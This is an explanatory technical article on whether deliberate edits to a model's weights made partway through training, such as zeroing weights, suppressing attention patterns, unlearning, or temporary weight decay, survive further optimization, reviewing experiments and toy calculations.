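# Do edits made to a model partway through training survive further optimization?

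## What it means for an edit to survive training

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, in many small steps. Developers and researchers sometimes intervene more directly by zeroing a group of weights, overwriting a fact, removing a topic, or confining some knowledge to one part of the network. An *edit* is a deliberate change to a model's weights, or to the way training updates them, that ordinary training on the data would not have made. *Continued training* means all the updates after an edit, whether the interrupted run resumes or someone adapts the finished model to a new purpose.

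Whether an edit survives further training matters to developers who want to remove a hazardous skill before releasing a model, or to correct a model halfway through an expensive run instead of starting again. Most experiments edit a finished model and then train it on something else, and their results apply only partly to edits made during a run.

### How a training run works

Training uses a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and their usual loss, cross-entropy, falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. The *gradient* contains the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance against its slope, and the learning rate controls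 that distance. Training then repeats the process with a new batch.

One of the models in *Nothing from Something* (2026) is small, with 124 million weights. It was trained for 98,000 steps, each on 480 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 48 billion tokens. Training took roughly 48 hours on two graphics processors. The final training loss was 2.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the correct next token.

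Large models seldom use the bare gradient step. Many use Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or a descendant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: the first moment *m*, or momentum, which averages recent gradients, and the second moment *v*, which averages their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps of a run, the update is

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

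where η is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The momentum smooths out noise between batches. Dividing by √v, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, gives smaller steps to weights with consistently large gradients and larger steps to weights with small ones. Together the averages make up the *optimizer state*. At the common setting of 0.9, *m* covers roughly the last ten steps. At 0.999, *v* needs on the order of 1,000 steps to settle, according to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), so for a while after a sudden edit the optimizer state still reflects the unedited weights.

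Most runs also shrink the weights by a small fraction at every step, which is called *weight decay*. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) pointed out that this isn't true under Adam, and proposed applying the shrinkage separately from the loss gradient. The resulting optimizer, AdamW, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, and adds the new update. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) points out that the weights are therefore a running average of past updates, in which old updates fade over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. The peak learning rate is 0.0004 in the official configuration for OLMo 2, one of the Allen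 Institute for AI's open language models, as reproduced in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026). With these values, the timescale is 25,000 steps. Decay alone therefore gradually shrinks a value that an edit writes into the weights, but it has no effect on a weight that an edit sets to zero.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Resuming training from it properly also requires the optimizer state, as *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) specifies for its own reruns of stretches of training. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, gives an example of a common learning-rate schedule. The rate rose briefly, stayed constant for most of the first 43.5 billion tokens and fell over the last 6.5 billion. An edit made late in such a run is followed by fewer and smaller training steps than one made early.

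*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, on a large and varied body of text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter, later stage on narrower data, such as example answers to instructions, and usually starts with a new schedule and an empty optimizer state.

### Survival in the weights and survival in behaviour

An edit survives in the weights if the edited weights keep their edited values, and in behaviour if the model still acts the way the edit was meant to make it act. Either can happen without the other. Further training can leave a zeroed weight at zero but rebuild its function elsewhere in the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, when they edited chat models so that they stopped refusing requests and then fine-tuned them. Training can also change nearly every weight slightly without changing the edited behaviour,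 because many settings of the weights compute almost the same thing.

Which sense of survival matters depends on the purpose of the edit. A developer who has removed knowledge of pathogens cares what the model can do, and weights that stay at zero don't help if the knowledge has returned through other weights. Someone who has confined a skill to chosen weights, in order to delete them later, needs the skill to stay confined there. A model may also behave as intended today but regain the old skill after a few dozen updates, which an ordinary test of its answers will not reveal.

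### Four kinds of continued training

Much of the disagreement between results comes from differences in the later training. The useful quantity to compare is *opposing pressure*, which is how much the later training rewards what the edit removed or penalizes what it added.

The closest case to a mid-run edit is resuming the same run. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) gives an example of a faithful resumption, in which the experimenters loaded the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model at step 925,000, restored the optimizer state and continued with the original data stream and learning-rate schedule, adding specialist documents for 100 steps. If an edit removes something that helped the model predict that data stream, resumed training pushes the model to learn it again. An edit that adds something faces milder pressure if the data merely fails to reinforce it. In *How Much Can We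 Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into the training of OLMo-7B partway through, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. They then continued pretraining for 25,000 steps, 13 percent of what remained of the run, and 87 percent of the gain disappeared. Forgetting in their experiments was also faster than weight decay alone would explain. They inserted data rather than editing the weights, but the result shows how quickly a resumed run can erase something its data does not reinforce.

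Further training on unrelated data often weakens a change made to a model earlier. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports on two versions of the language model Qwen3-32B that had been fine-tuned to show a desired behaviour and were then trained on benign, unrelated material. One version lost 88 percent of the installed change at its worst point. The other, which had gone through an additional training stage before the behaviour was installed, lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the behaviour was installed by fine-tuning rather than by an edit.

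Ordinary fine-tuning data usually puts some opposing pressure on an edit, even if nobody planned it. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and estimate that about 0.1 percent of its answers are refusals. These refusals are easy to overlook when choosing a dataset, but they train the models toward the behavior the edit had removed.

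*Deliberate retraining* on the removed material is the harshest test per step, and it is standard in research on *unlearning*, which is training or editing that aims to make a model lose specific knowledge. The *forget set* is the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data on which the model should still perform well. *Relearning* is the return of the lost knowledge, which experimenters measure by how much data or how many steps it takes. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, train on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates and use the strongest recovery as their result. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) describes a gentler test, with five passes over the forget set at a fixed low learning rate and accuracy recorded after each pass.

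An edit that withstands deliberate retraining will not always withstand the other three conditions. Deliberate retraining is concentrated but short, while a resumed pretraining run may contain only traces of the removed material but continue for hundreds of thousands of steps. Predicting the outcome of one from the other requires knowing how recovery depends on both the concentration of that material and the length of training.

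### Two controls: an unedited twin and a never-learned baseline

Continued training changes a model whether or not anyone has edited it, so comparing the edited model before and after training mixes what happened to the edit with changes that would have occurred anyway. Researchers can separate the two by also training an *unedited twin*, which starts from the same checkpoint and goes through the same training without the edit.

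*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) compares pairs of training branches in a one-layer network that learns addition modulo 97. Both branches start from the same weights and optimizer state, use the same random seed and see identical batches in the same order. They differ only in the intervention, which triples weight decay for 200 steps. Before measuring anything, Truong ran control branches twice and required bit-identical results. Truong then ran three pairs from each checkpoint, each pair with its own sequence of batches, to separate the checkpoint's effect on the response from the effect of the later batches. The checkpoint accounted for 93 percent of the relevant variation in the response after 500 steps, 59 percent after 1,000 and 53 percent after 2,000. A single pair therefore becomes less informative as training continues,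 which is a problem because whether an edit survives is a question about the long run.

Shared randomness matters most for early edits. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small image classifier with identical noise and perturbed one of them. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions. The same perturbations had far less effect once training was 0.5 percent complete. An early edit therefore also needs a comparison with a random change of the same size. Otherwise, the experimenter may credit the edit with an effect that any small change would have had. Kwok and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the raw distance between two sets of weights. In their image classifiers, this distance correlated closely with a functional measure of separation, which is how far the loss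 rises on the straight line between the two networks. In fine-tuned language models, the two measures had little or no correlation.

In another experiment, Glass and colleagues edited five models to answer more briefly and then trained them by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The edited models ended at an average of 59.4 tokens per answer, about 48 fewer than the original models' 107.8. Their unedited twins also came down to 95.9 under the same training, so comparing the edited models only with the originals would overstate the edit's surviving effect by about 12 tokens.

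An unedited twin can also mislead if it already scores near the maximum, because its score can hardly rise even if fine-tuning pushes scores up. For the refusal edit, the unedited twins refused 90 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 94 percent after, and Glass and colleagues read this as a sign that the data does not simply produce high refusal rates in any model. But four of the five models already refused at least 96 percent before fine-tuning. The fifth, SOLAR-10.7B, rose from 60 to 79 percent, and because it was unedited, the rise cannot have come from undoing an edit.

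An edit that removes knowledge needs a second control, a *never-learned baseline*, which is a model trained from the beginning without the forget set (the data to be removed). Any capable model will learn the forget set if trained on it, so recovery alone doesn't show that the edit left knowledge behind. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of passes a model needs to regain its original accuracy on the removed data, and warns that this number can mislead by itself. If the edited model relearns the forget set faster than the baseline learns it, some of the old knowledge remained after the edit.

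Lee and colleagues pretrained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs matched almost perfectly in both languages, and its behaviour no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A fresh network that had learned to imitate the same English-only model had no such head start, so the advantage came from the bilingual model's old weights rather than from the imitation.

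Unlearned models can relearn a forgotten class faster or slower than a baseline model that never learned it. *UNO* (2025) reports results for image generators after 50 updates of relearning. Every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the baseline did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Slower relearning does not necessarily mean better removal, since unlearning could also have damaged the model's ability to learn that class. The baseline also requires training a second model from scratch, and the UNO experimenters omitted the comparison for their largest dataset because of the compute required.

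### Two toy examples

Two small calculations show why weights and behaviour recover at different speeds. They are illustrations, far simpler than any real network.

**Illustration 1: a displaced weight.** Suppose a weight is a distance *x* from the value that minimizes the loss, and the loss is ½hx². The curvature *h* is large if the loss rises steeply away from the minimum and small if it is nearly flat. The slope is *hx*, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step turns *x* into (1 − 0.01h)x. An edit that moves the weight away from the minimum therefore shrinks by that factor at every step. If h = 1, the factor is 0.99 and half the displacement is gone after about 69 steps. If h = 0.001, losing half takes about 69,000 steps, or about 70% of the 98,000-step run described above. If h = 0, the slope is zero and the edit does not shrink at all.

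Real networks have both steep and flat directions. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports all the curvatures of a very small language model. The largest is about 217, and most are near zero. For the larger GPT-2 Medium, *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) reports that 34 directions account for 94.5 percent of the total "spectral energy", a measure of how much of the curvature each direction holds. A typical edit moves the weights along both steep and flat directions. Suppose one moves them equally far along a direction with h = 1 and another with h = 0.001. After 1,000 steps, training has removed 99.9 percent of the extra loss the edit caused, but the weights are still 70 percent as far from their old position as they were just after the edit.

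**Illustration 2: a shared repair.** Suppose an output is the sum of *N* weights, each equal to 1/N, and its target is 1. Setting one weight to zero lowers the output to 1 − 1/N. If training then resumes with gradient descent on the squared error, all *N* weights rise equally, because each has the same effect on the sum, until the output returns to 1. Each weight gains an equal share of the missing 1/N, which is 1/N², so the zeroed weight ends at 1/N of its old value. With ten weights of 0.1 each, the nine intact weights finish at 0.11 and the zeroed one at 0.01, so nine tenths of the edit remains even though the output has fully recovered.

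This is another form of the displaced-weight example. The loss has curvature *N* in the direction that raises all the weights equally and zero curvature in every direction that leaves their sum unchanged. Training corrects the part of the edit that affects the output, but the loss has no gradient that would change the rest.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer linear network that relies on an unwanted input. The edit deletes the direction that carries this input from the hidden layer and keeps it deleted at every later training step. The weights along the deleted direction receive no gradient and stay exactly as they were, but reliance on the unwanted input begins to grow back from the first step, along directions the network already uses for its legitimate inputs. If the unwanted input correlates strongly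 with a legitimate one, recovery has two phases. In the fast phase, the network regains about half of its old reliance and, by using the legitimate input as a substitute, recovers most of its lost performance. The slow phase restores the rest. At a correlation of 0.9, the slow phase is 19 times slower than the fast one, so an experimenter who stopped between them would report that half of the edit's effect had survived, even though none of it lasts to the end of training.

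All of these models are simplified. The two toy examples use plain gradient descent, whereas Adam takes larger steps where gradients are small, so 69,000 steps may be a serious overestimate for Adam. The examples also have no batch noise and hold the curvature fixed, although *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes how the steepest directions tend to grow steeper during training. Weight decay changes the second example in particular, because it multiplies the differences between the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. The zeroed weight would then move slowly back towards an equal share, with half the difference gone after about 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.1. Finally, both examples assume that the loss in later training is lowest when the old output is fully restored. On unrelated data the loss may have no slope along the edited direction, and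 how the weights drift then depends on decay, noise and whatever changes the new task causes.

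## An attention pattern suppressed early in pretraining, then allowed

Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, pretrained BERT-base, a language model design that Google released in 2018, with a penalty on one attention pattern. They applied the penalty from the first training step, removed it at a chosen later step, and checked whether the pattern then appeared. The penalty changes how training updates the weights but does not overwrite any of them, like weight decay applied for only part of a run.

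The data and the main task stayed the same throughout, so this case is close to editing a model and then resuming training. But the pattern normally forms only after about 20,000 steps, and the most informative penalties ended long before that. The experiment therefore tests whether preventing a structure from forming has lasting effects, which may differ from the effects of removing one the model already uses.

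### Syntactic attention and how to penalize it

Chen and colleagues trained BERT by hiding 15 percent of the tokens in each passage and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. The model gathers information from that text through *attention heads*. For each word, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the words in the passage and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. BERT-base has 144 heads, and during ordinary training some specialize in grammar. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "ugly" to the noun it modifies, while another links "nests" to its verb. This specialization is called *syntactic attention structure*.

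To measure it, Chen and colleagues compared attention with the output of an automatic parser, which assigns each word a "parent", the word it depends on. They took a head's strongest attention link to or from a word as the head's prediction of that word's parent. For each type of grammatical relation, they picked the most accurate head. They then computed the share of all words in 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents whose parents these heads predicted correctly. This share is called the *unlabeled attachment score*.

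In ordinary training, the attachment score jumps at the start of a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards the model improves on BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability. This order suggests that the attention pattern supports the grammatical skill. But across 25 public BERT runs with different random seeds, the attachment score correlated with neither the loss nor BLiMP accuracy, which is why Chen and colleagues wanted to intervene in training.

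Their penalty adds one term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss on the hidden words, and the sum runs over all pairs of words that the parser links. γ(i, j) is the highest attention from word i to word j in any head of any layer, plus the highest from j to i. Moving the pattern to a different head therefore doesn't avoid the penalty. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it. For suppression, Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.001, and "release" means setting λ to zero.

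For each setting, they trained three models with different seeds. Each step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps cover about 13 billion tokens. They planned runs of a million steps but analyzed only the first 300,000, because longer runs often became unstable.

### Brief suppression gave a small, temporary advantage

The table shows averages for four kinds of training, at 100,000 and 300,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the experimenters briefly fine-tuned each model on them before scoring it. A lower loss is better, as are higher scores on the other two measures.

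| Treatment of the pattern | Loss, 100k | Loss, 300k | GLUE, 100k | GLUE, 300k | BLiMP, 100k | BLiMP, 300k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

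At 100,000 steps, the ordinary model's loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 17 percent for the correct hidden token, compared with 13 percent under permanent suppression and 9 percent under permanent promotion. The model seems to need some syntactic attention for grammar, but forcing more of it interferes with other things it has to learn. With the penalty still on, the suppressed model nearly caught up on GLUE by step 300,000 but remained well behind on BLiMP. Other mechanisms can apparently replace much of the pattern's contribution to general language tasks, but less of its contribution to grammar.

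At 100,000 steps, the model allowed to use the pattern from step 3,000 had a lower loss than the ordinary model. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.02. Chen and colleagues had picked step 3,000 because it gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, so the comparison is biased in that model's favor. The model made no significant gain on GLUE or BLiMP, and its advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

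The suppression was also milder than 3,000 steps at the full learning rate would have been, because the rate rose to its peak over the first 10,000 steps. If it rose linearly, as is usual, the penalized period amounts to about 450 steps at the full rate.

The brief suppression did have some lasting effect, however. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers. The briefly suppressed models differed from the ordinary ones more than ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other, and the gap stopped shrinking. A developer who looked only at the average benchmark scores, which had converged, would conclude that the edit had no lasting effect.

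### Longer suppression blocked the pattern, at least for 100,000 steps

While the penalty is on, the loss curve has its own sharp bend near step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute it to an "alternative strategy", in which the model relies on the meaning of distant words rather than nearby grammar. Their evidence is indirect. Around this point the model gets better at guessing a hidden word in long stretches of text, and only later in short ones. It also attends to a few words that are not especially close to the target.

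When the penalty was lifted early, before this transition, the attachment score jumped sooner and higher than in ordinary training. With longer suppression, the jump came later and was smaller, until there was no clear jump at all. Models were worst on every measure when the penalty was lifted during the transition. Lifting it afterward did limited damage to model quality, even though the attention pattern did not recover.

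Late-released models had less time to learn the pattern before the measurement at 100,000 steps. To check whether this explained the result, Chen and colleagues also measured every model 50,000 steps after its release, and the results were broadly the same. A shrinking learning rate can't explain the result either, because the rate fell linearly over the planned million steps and was still about 90 percent of its peak at step 100,000.

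Chen and colleagues describe these findings inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that suppression past the transition blocks the pattern "long-term" and that the transition seems to end a critical learning period. In an appendix, they write that the model learns the suppressed behaviours as soon as training permits them, so no critical period exists. In another, they write that the critical period does not continue to hold "at scale".

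Immediate learning fairly describes only early release, because the attachment score shows no comparable recovery after late release. The remark about scale is based on the comparison at 300,000 steps, where the model released at step 3,000 no longer beats the ordinary one. That comparison shows that the benefit of brief suppression fades, but not that the harm from long suppression does, because the 300,000-step results include no late-released model. The "long-term" block is therefore established for about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the planned run, and it is unknown whether the pattern would have come back later.

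The pattern's failure to return at all is odd, because models without it have a higher loss, so resumed training should favour it. A plausible explanation is that gradient descent responds only to the local slope of the loss. Once the alternative strategy predicts many of the words that syntactic attention would have helped with, a small step towards syntactic attention lowers the loss only slightly, even if the fully developed pattern would be better. Chen and colleagues did not measure those slopes, but their account of two competing strategies fits this explanation. If it is right, how strongly later training pushes against an edit depends on what the model learned while the edit was in force, as well as on the data that follows.

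### Is it a critical learning period?

The term "critical period" comes from biology. A kitten that has one eye kept closed during a certain stage of early life may never gain normal vision in that eye, even after it is opened. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They blurred the training images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the data), they restored the sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network got the same amount of clean training.

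Networks trained on blurred images for longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with normally trained networks, and their final error was up to three times as high. A second experiment varied the starting point of a 40-epoch blur. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of rapid learning, and little or none when it began late. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, which rules out the explanation that later steps were too small to repair the damage.

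Networks recovered quickly and without lasting damage from training on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because a network trained on blurred images learns something false (that fine detail doesn't exist), while one trained on noise learns very little about images.

Achille and colleagues looked for a cause in the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights shift slightly. Its total rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. Blur also moved the information from the middle layers of the network to the upper ones. The middle layers recovered much of their role if sharp images returned early, but the distribution barely changed if the images returned late. This evidence is detailed but correlational.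 *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later found critical periods in much simpler networks that can be analyzed mathematically, and traced them to the networks' depth and the structure of the data.

By this standard, the 3,000-step suppression in BERT does not reveal a critical period, since it caused no lasting impairment. Suppression past step 6,000 looks more like one, but only for the attention pattern itself. The case for a critical period in the model's abilities is weaker. Achille and colleagues gave their networks time to converge, whereas the ordinary BERT's loss was still falling substantially after step 100,000. Longer blur also did more damage to the image classifiers, while in BERT, lifting the suppression was most harmful in the middle of the transition and less harmful later. Chen and colleagues suggest that changing the training objective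 is especially risky while the model is reorganizing, which is different from a critical period.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, also restricted language models early in training. They limited the models' working memory at the start, then gradually relaxed the limit to imitate how children develop. Their aim was more efficient learning, so the design is closer to the brief suppression in BERT than to the blurred images.

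### Suppressing induction heads

Much of the work on suppressing attention patterns since *Sudden Drops in the Loss* appeared in September 2023 concerns *induction heads*, which copy from earlier in a text. If "Ada" appears again after "Ada Lovelace", an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". These heads also form abruptly during ordinary training. Four groups have prevented them from forming or weakened them, but none reports lifting the suppression and continuing training, so their results show how a model behaves under a lasting restriction.

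*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) comes closest to repeating the BERT experiment. Aoyama and Wilcox applied the same syntactic penalty to two-layer models that predict the next token, and in other runs penalized the copying pattern instead. The copying penalty stayed on for the full 10 billion tokens of training and brought the induction score almost to zero. They measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times while the penalties were still in place.

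In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) delayed or prevented the formation of the induction mechanism in a 3-million-parameter model by giving less weight to the training tokens that most encourage it. They set the weighting once, before training, and left adjusting it during training to future work.

Spare heads in the network may undermine any such intervention. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a toy network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active throughout, and repeated this for each head. Each one learned the copying task almost perfectly without the other seven, but more slowly than the full network did.

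Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to copy when training a much larger model, with a billion weights. They left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 percent of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. A control model reached 93.5 percent with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out, so the drop in accuracy depended on which tokens were left out. The suppression lasted to the end of the main run at step 19,900, but the researchers never restored the incentive to copy.

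Before settling on this method, Şahin and colleagues tried two others that failed. One was a penalty on the induction pattern, much like the penalty on syntactic attention. The pattern weakened as intended and stayed weak in the attention scores, but the model still learned to copy by reading the information from a neighbouring position.

Of all these experiments, the other failed method comes closest to removing a structure in the middle of a run. In a model with 160 million weights, Şahin and colleagues reset any head to random values once its induction score passed 0.3, then continued training on the same data. The model formed about three times as many induction heads as it would have without the resets. When they also cleared the optimizer state for those heads, training stalled and the induction scores of all the heads rose. They did not follow up on these exploratory runs, so the exact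 numbers deserve little trust. Still, the resets never eliminated copying, which continued to lower the loss on the training data.

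## Weight decay applied for only part of a run

Developers normally leave weight decay on for a whole run. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) switched it off partway and followed the models to the end of training. The decay acted on every weight matrix in the hidden layers, regardless of what the matrix had learned.

Applying weight decay for only part of a run is close to editing a model partway through training. The run continues on the same data, and each edited run has a matching unedited run for comparison. But shrinking all the weights doesn't remove any particular skill, so the experiment is better evidence on how long a general disturbance lasts than on whether a deleted ability would return.

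### Muon and the relative size of a step

The models were trained with Muon, an optimizer that Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024). Large models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 were also trained with it, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which describes a faster version. Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients, much like Adam's first moment, but has no second moment. It also treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its *singular values*. Muon keeps the directions of the summed-gradient matrix, sets all its singular values to about 1 and multiplies the result by the learning rate. The size of the update therefore hardly depends on how large the gradients were.

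The *norm* of a matrix, or its length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the smallest model, which has 162 million weights, a 768-by-768 matrix starts with a norm of about 28. Muon's update has about the same norm before it is multiplied by the learning rate of 0.01, so the first update changes the matrix by about 1 percent. If decay had already cut the matrix's norm to a quarter of its starting value, the same update would change the matrix by about 4 percent.

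Relative changes matter because language models rescale the signals between their layers. Wen, Dang and colleagues explain in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) that doubling every entry of a matrix therefore has little effect on the output, and the loss depends mainly on the matrix's direction. Arefin and colleagues define the *relative step size* as the part of the weight change that is perpendicular to the current weights, divided by the norm of those weights. This measure excludes the change made by decay itself, which shrinks the matrix without changing its direction.

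### Behind for most of the run, ahead at the end

The main experiment used a model with 1.4 billion weights and 28,000 updates, about 29 billion tokens. Decay was on for the first 12,320 updates, or 44 percent of the run, with λ = 0.15. At each of those updates, decay shrank the existing weights by 0.15 percent. By the end of the window, about a hundred-millionth of the initial values remained, and an update made 460 steps earlier had shrunk by half. The norms of the matrices were 12 to 16 percent of those in the unedited twin.

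The loss differences below are in nats, or natural-log units. A gap of 0.1 nats means that the better model typically gives the correct next token about 10 percent more probability. When decay ended, the edited model was 0.2616 nats worse than its twin. It caught up only at update 20,440, about 8,000 updates later and 73 percent of the way through training, and finished 0.0275 nats better. It was also 0.0264 nats better than the best constant decay setting the researchers tried. Its weight norms were still only 60 to 66 percent of the twin's, so the edit partly survived in the weights even though its effect on the loss had reversed.

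This result comes from a single pair of runs, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. In five pairs of runs with the 162-million-weight model, weight decay over the first tenth of training lowered the final loss by 0.0172 nats on average, while the standard deviation of final loss between seeds was only about 0.003 nats.

With 3.4 billion weights, the 44 percent schedule left the model 0.385 nats behind. The model moved ahead for good only at update 62,200 of 66,000 and finished 0.005 nats better. Stopping decay after 12,320 updates, as in the smaller model, gave a gain of 0.019 nats. All the early schedules at this size also raised average accuracy on five standard tests by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points over no decay. At 405 million and 1.4 billion weights, the early schedules showed no clear advantage over constant decay on these tests.

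### Start, length and time of measurement

Moving a window of weight decay later in the run can reverse its effect. In the 162-million-weight model, decay for a tenth of training improved the final loss by 0.018 nats if it began immediately and by 0.024 if it began 20 percent of the way through, but worsened it by 0.006 if it began at 60 percent. All three windows multiply the existing weights by the same factor. The late window also hurt the models with 405 million and 1.4 billion weights.

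A late window leaves less time for recovery, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Arefin and colleagues also compared the 405-million-weight models 2,430 updates after decay had ended. By then both early windows had produced a gain, but the late one had not. The comparison with the late window is less clean because the learning rate was falling by that point. Of the two early windows, the one at the very start was better after equal recovery time, but the one that began at 20 percent was better at the end of the run.

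Applying weight decay for longer lowers the final loss only up to a point. The table shows the change in final loss relative to no decay when decay of λ = 0.3 starts when training does and lasts for the given share of the run. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million weights | not run | −0.018 | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.014 | +0.028 |
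| 405 million weights | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.028 | +0.011 | +0.088 |

At this strength, weight decay helps only if it stops before the run does. The result also depends on more than the total shrinkage. In a longer experiment, three schedules each scaled the initial weights to about 12 percent of their size, but the gain more than doubled as the decay window grew from 700 updates to 3,564.

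The kind of text that seems to benefit most from early decay depends on when the benefit is measured. When early decay ended, its advantage over weak constant decay was largest on computer code (0.120 nats) and smallest on mathematics (0.028 nats). By the end of training, the advantage on code had fallen to 0.008 nats, slightly less than the 0.010 nats on mathematics.

### Why the difference fades slowly

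After decay stops, both runs follow the same update rule, yet their relative steps take thousands of updates to converge. The reason is mostly geometric. Let W be a weight matrix, ΔW its change in one update, and *a* the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of W. After the first few hundred updates, *a* is within about 2 percent of the relative step size. The squared norm after an update is

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

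The middle term is zero if the update is perpendicular to the existing weights and positive if it points partly along them. While the learning rate is constant, all of Muon's updates have nearly the same norm. Dividing the whole equation by ‖ΔW‖² therefore gives a rule for the relative steps:

1/a² (next) ≈ 1/a² (now) + 1 + 2κ

where κ = ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / ‖ΔW‖². With perpendicular updates, κ is zero and 1/a² grows by 1 each time. Updates that partly repeat earlier ones make it grow faster.

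If κ is similar in the two runs, 1/a² grows by the same amount in both at every update. The gap between the two values stays as large as it was when decay ended, but it shrinks relative to the values themselves. Suppose 1/a² is 30,000 in the unedited run and 10,000 in the edited one, and every update adds 40 to both.

| Updates after decay ends | 1/a², unedited | 1/a², edited | Relative step, unedited | Relative step, edited | Ratio of steps |
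|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.58% | 1.00% | 1.73 |
| 750 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.41% | 0.50% | 1.22 |
| 2,250 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 0.29% | 0.32% | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 430,000 | 410,000 | 0.15% | 0.16% | 1.02 |

Once the ratio here is close to 1, each halving of the excess takes about twice as long as the one before, whereas the displaced weight in the first toy example loses half its displacement in a fixed number of steps.

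Measurements on the 162-million-weight model roughly fit this account. Between updates 400 and 2,800, the inverse squared relative step grew about fourfold, and the ratio between the runs fell from 1.6–1.8 to about 1.1. The gap should have stayed constant, but it varied by up to 54 percent in one of the six types of matrix. In every type, it ended within 26 percent of its starting value. The researchers also temporarily raised the learning rate, which has the opposite effect of making the weights larger. Relative steps were still smaller long afterwards, as the rule predicts, and all three runs with this change finished with a higher loss.

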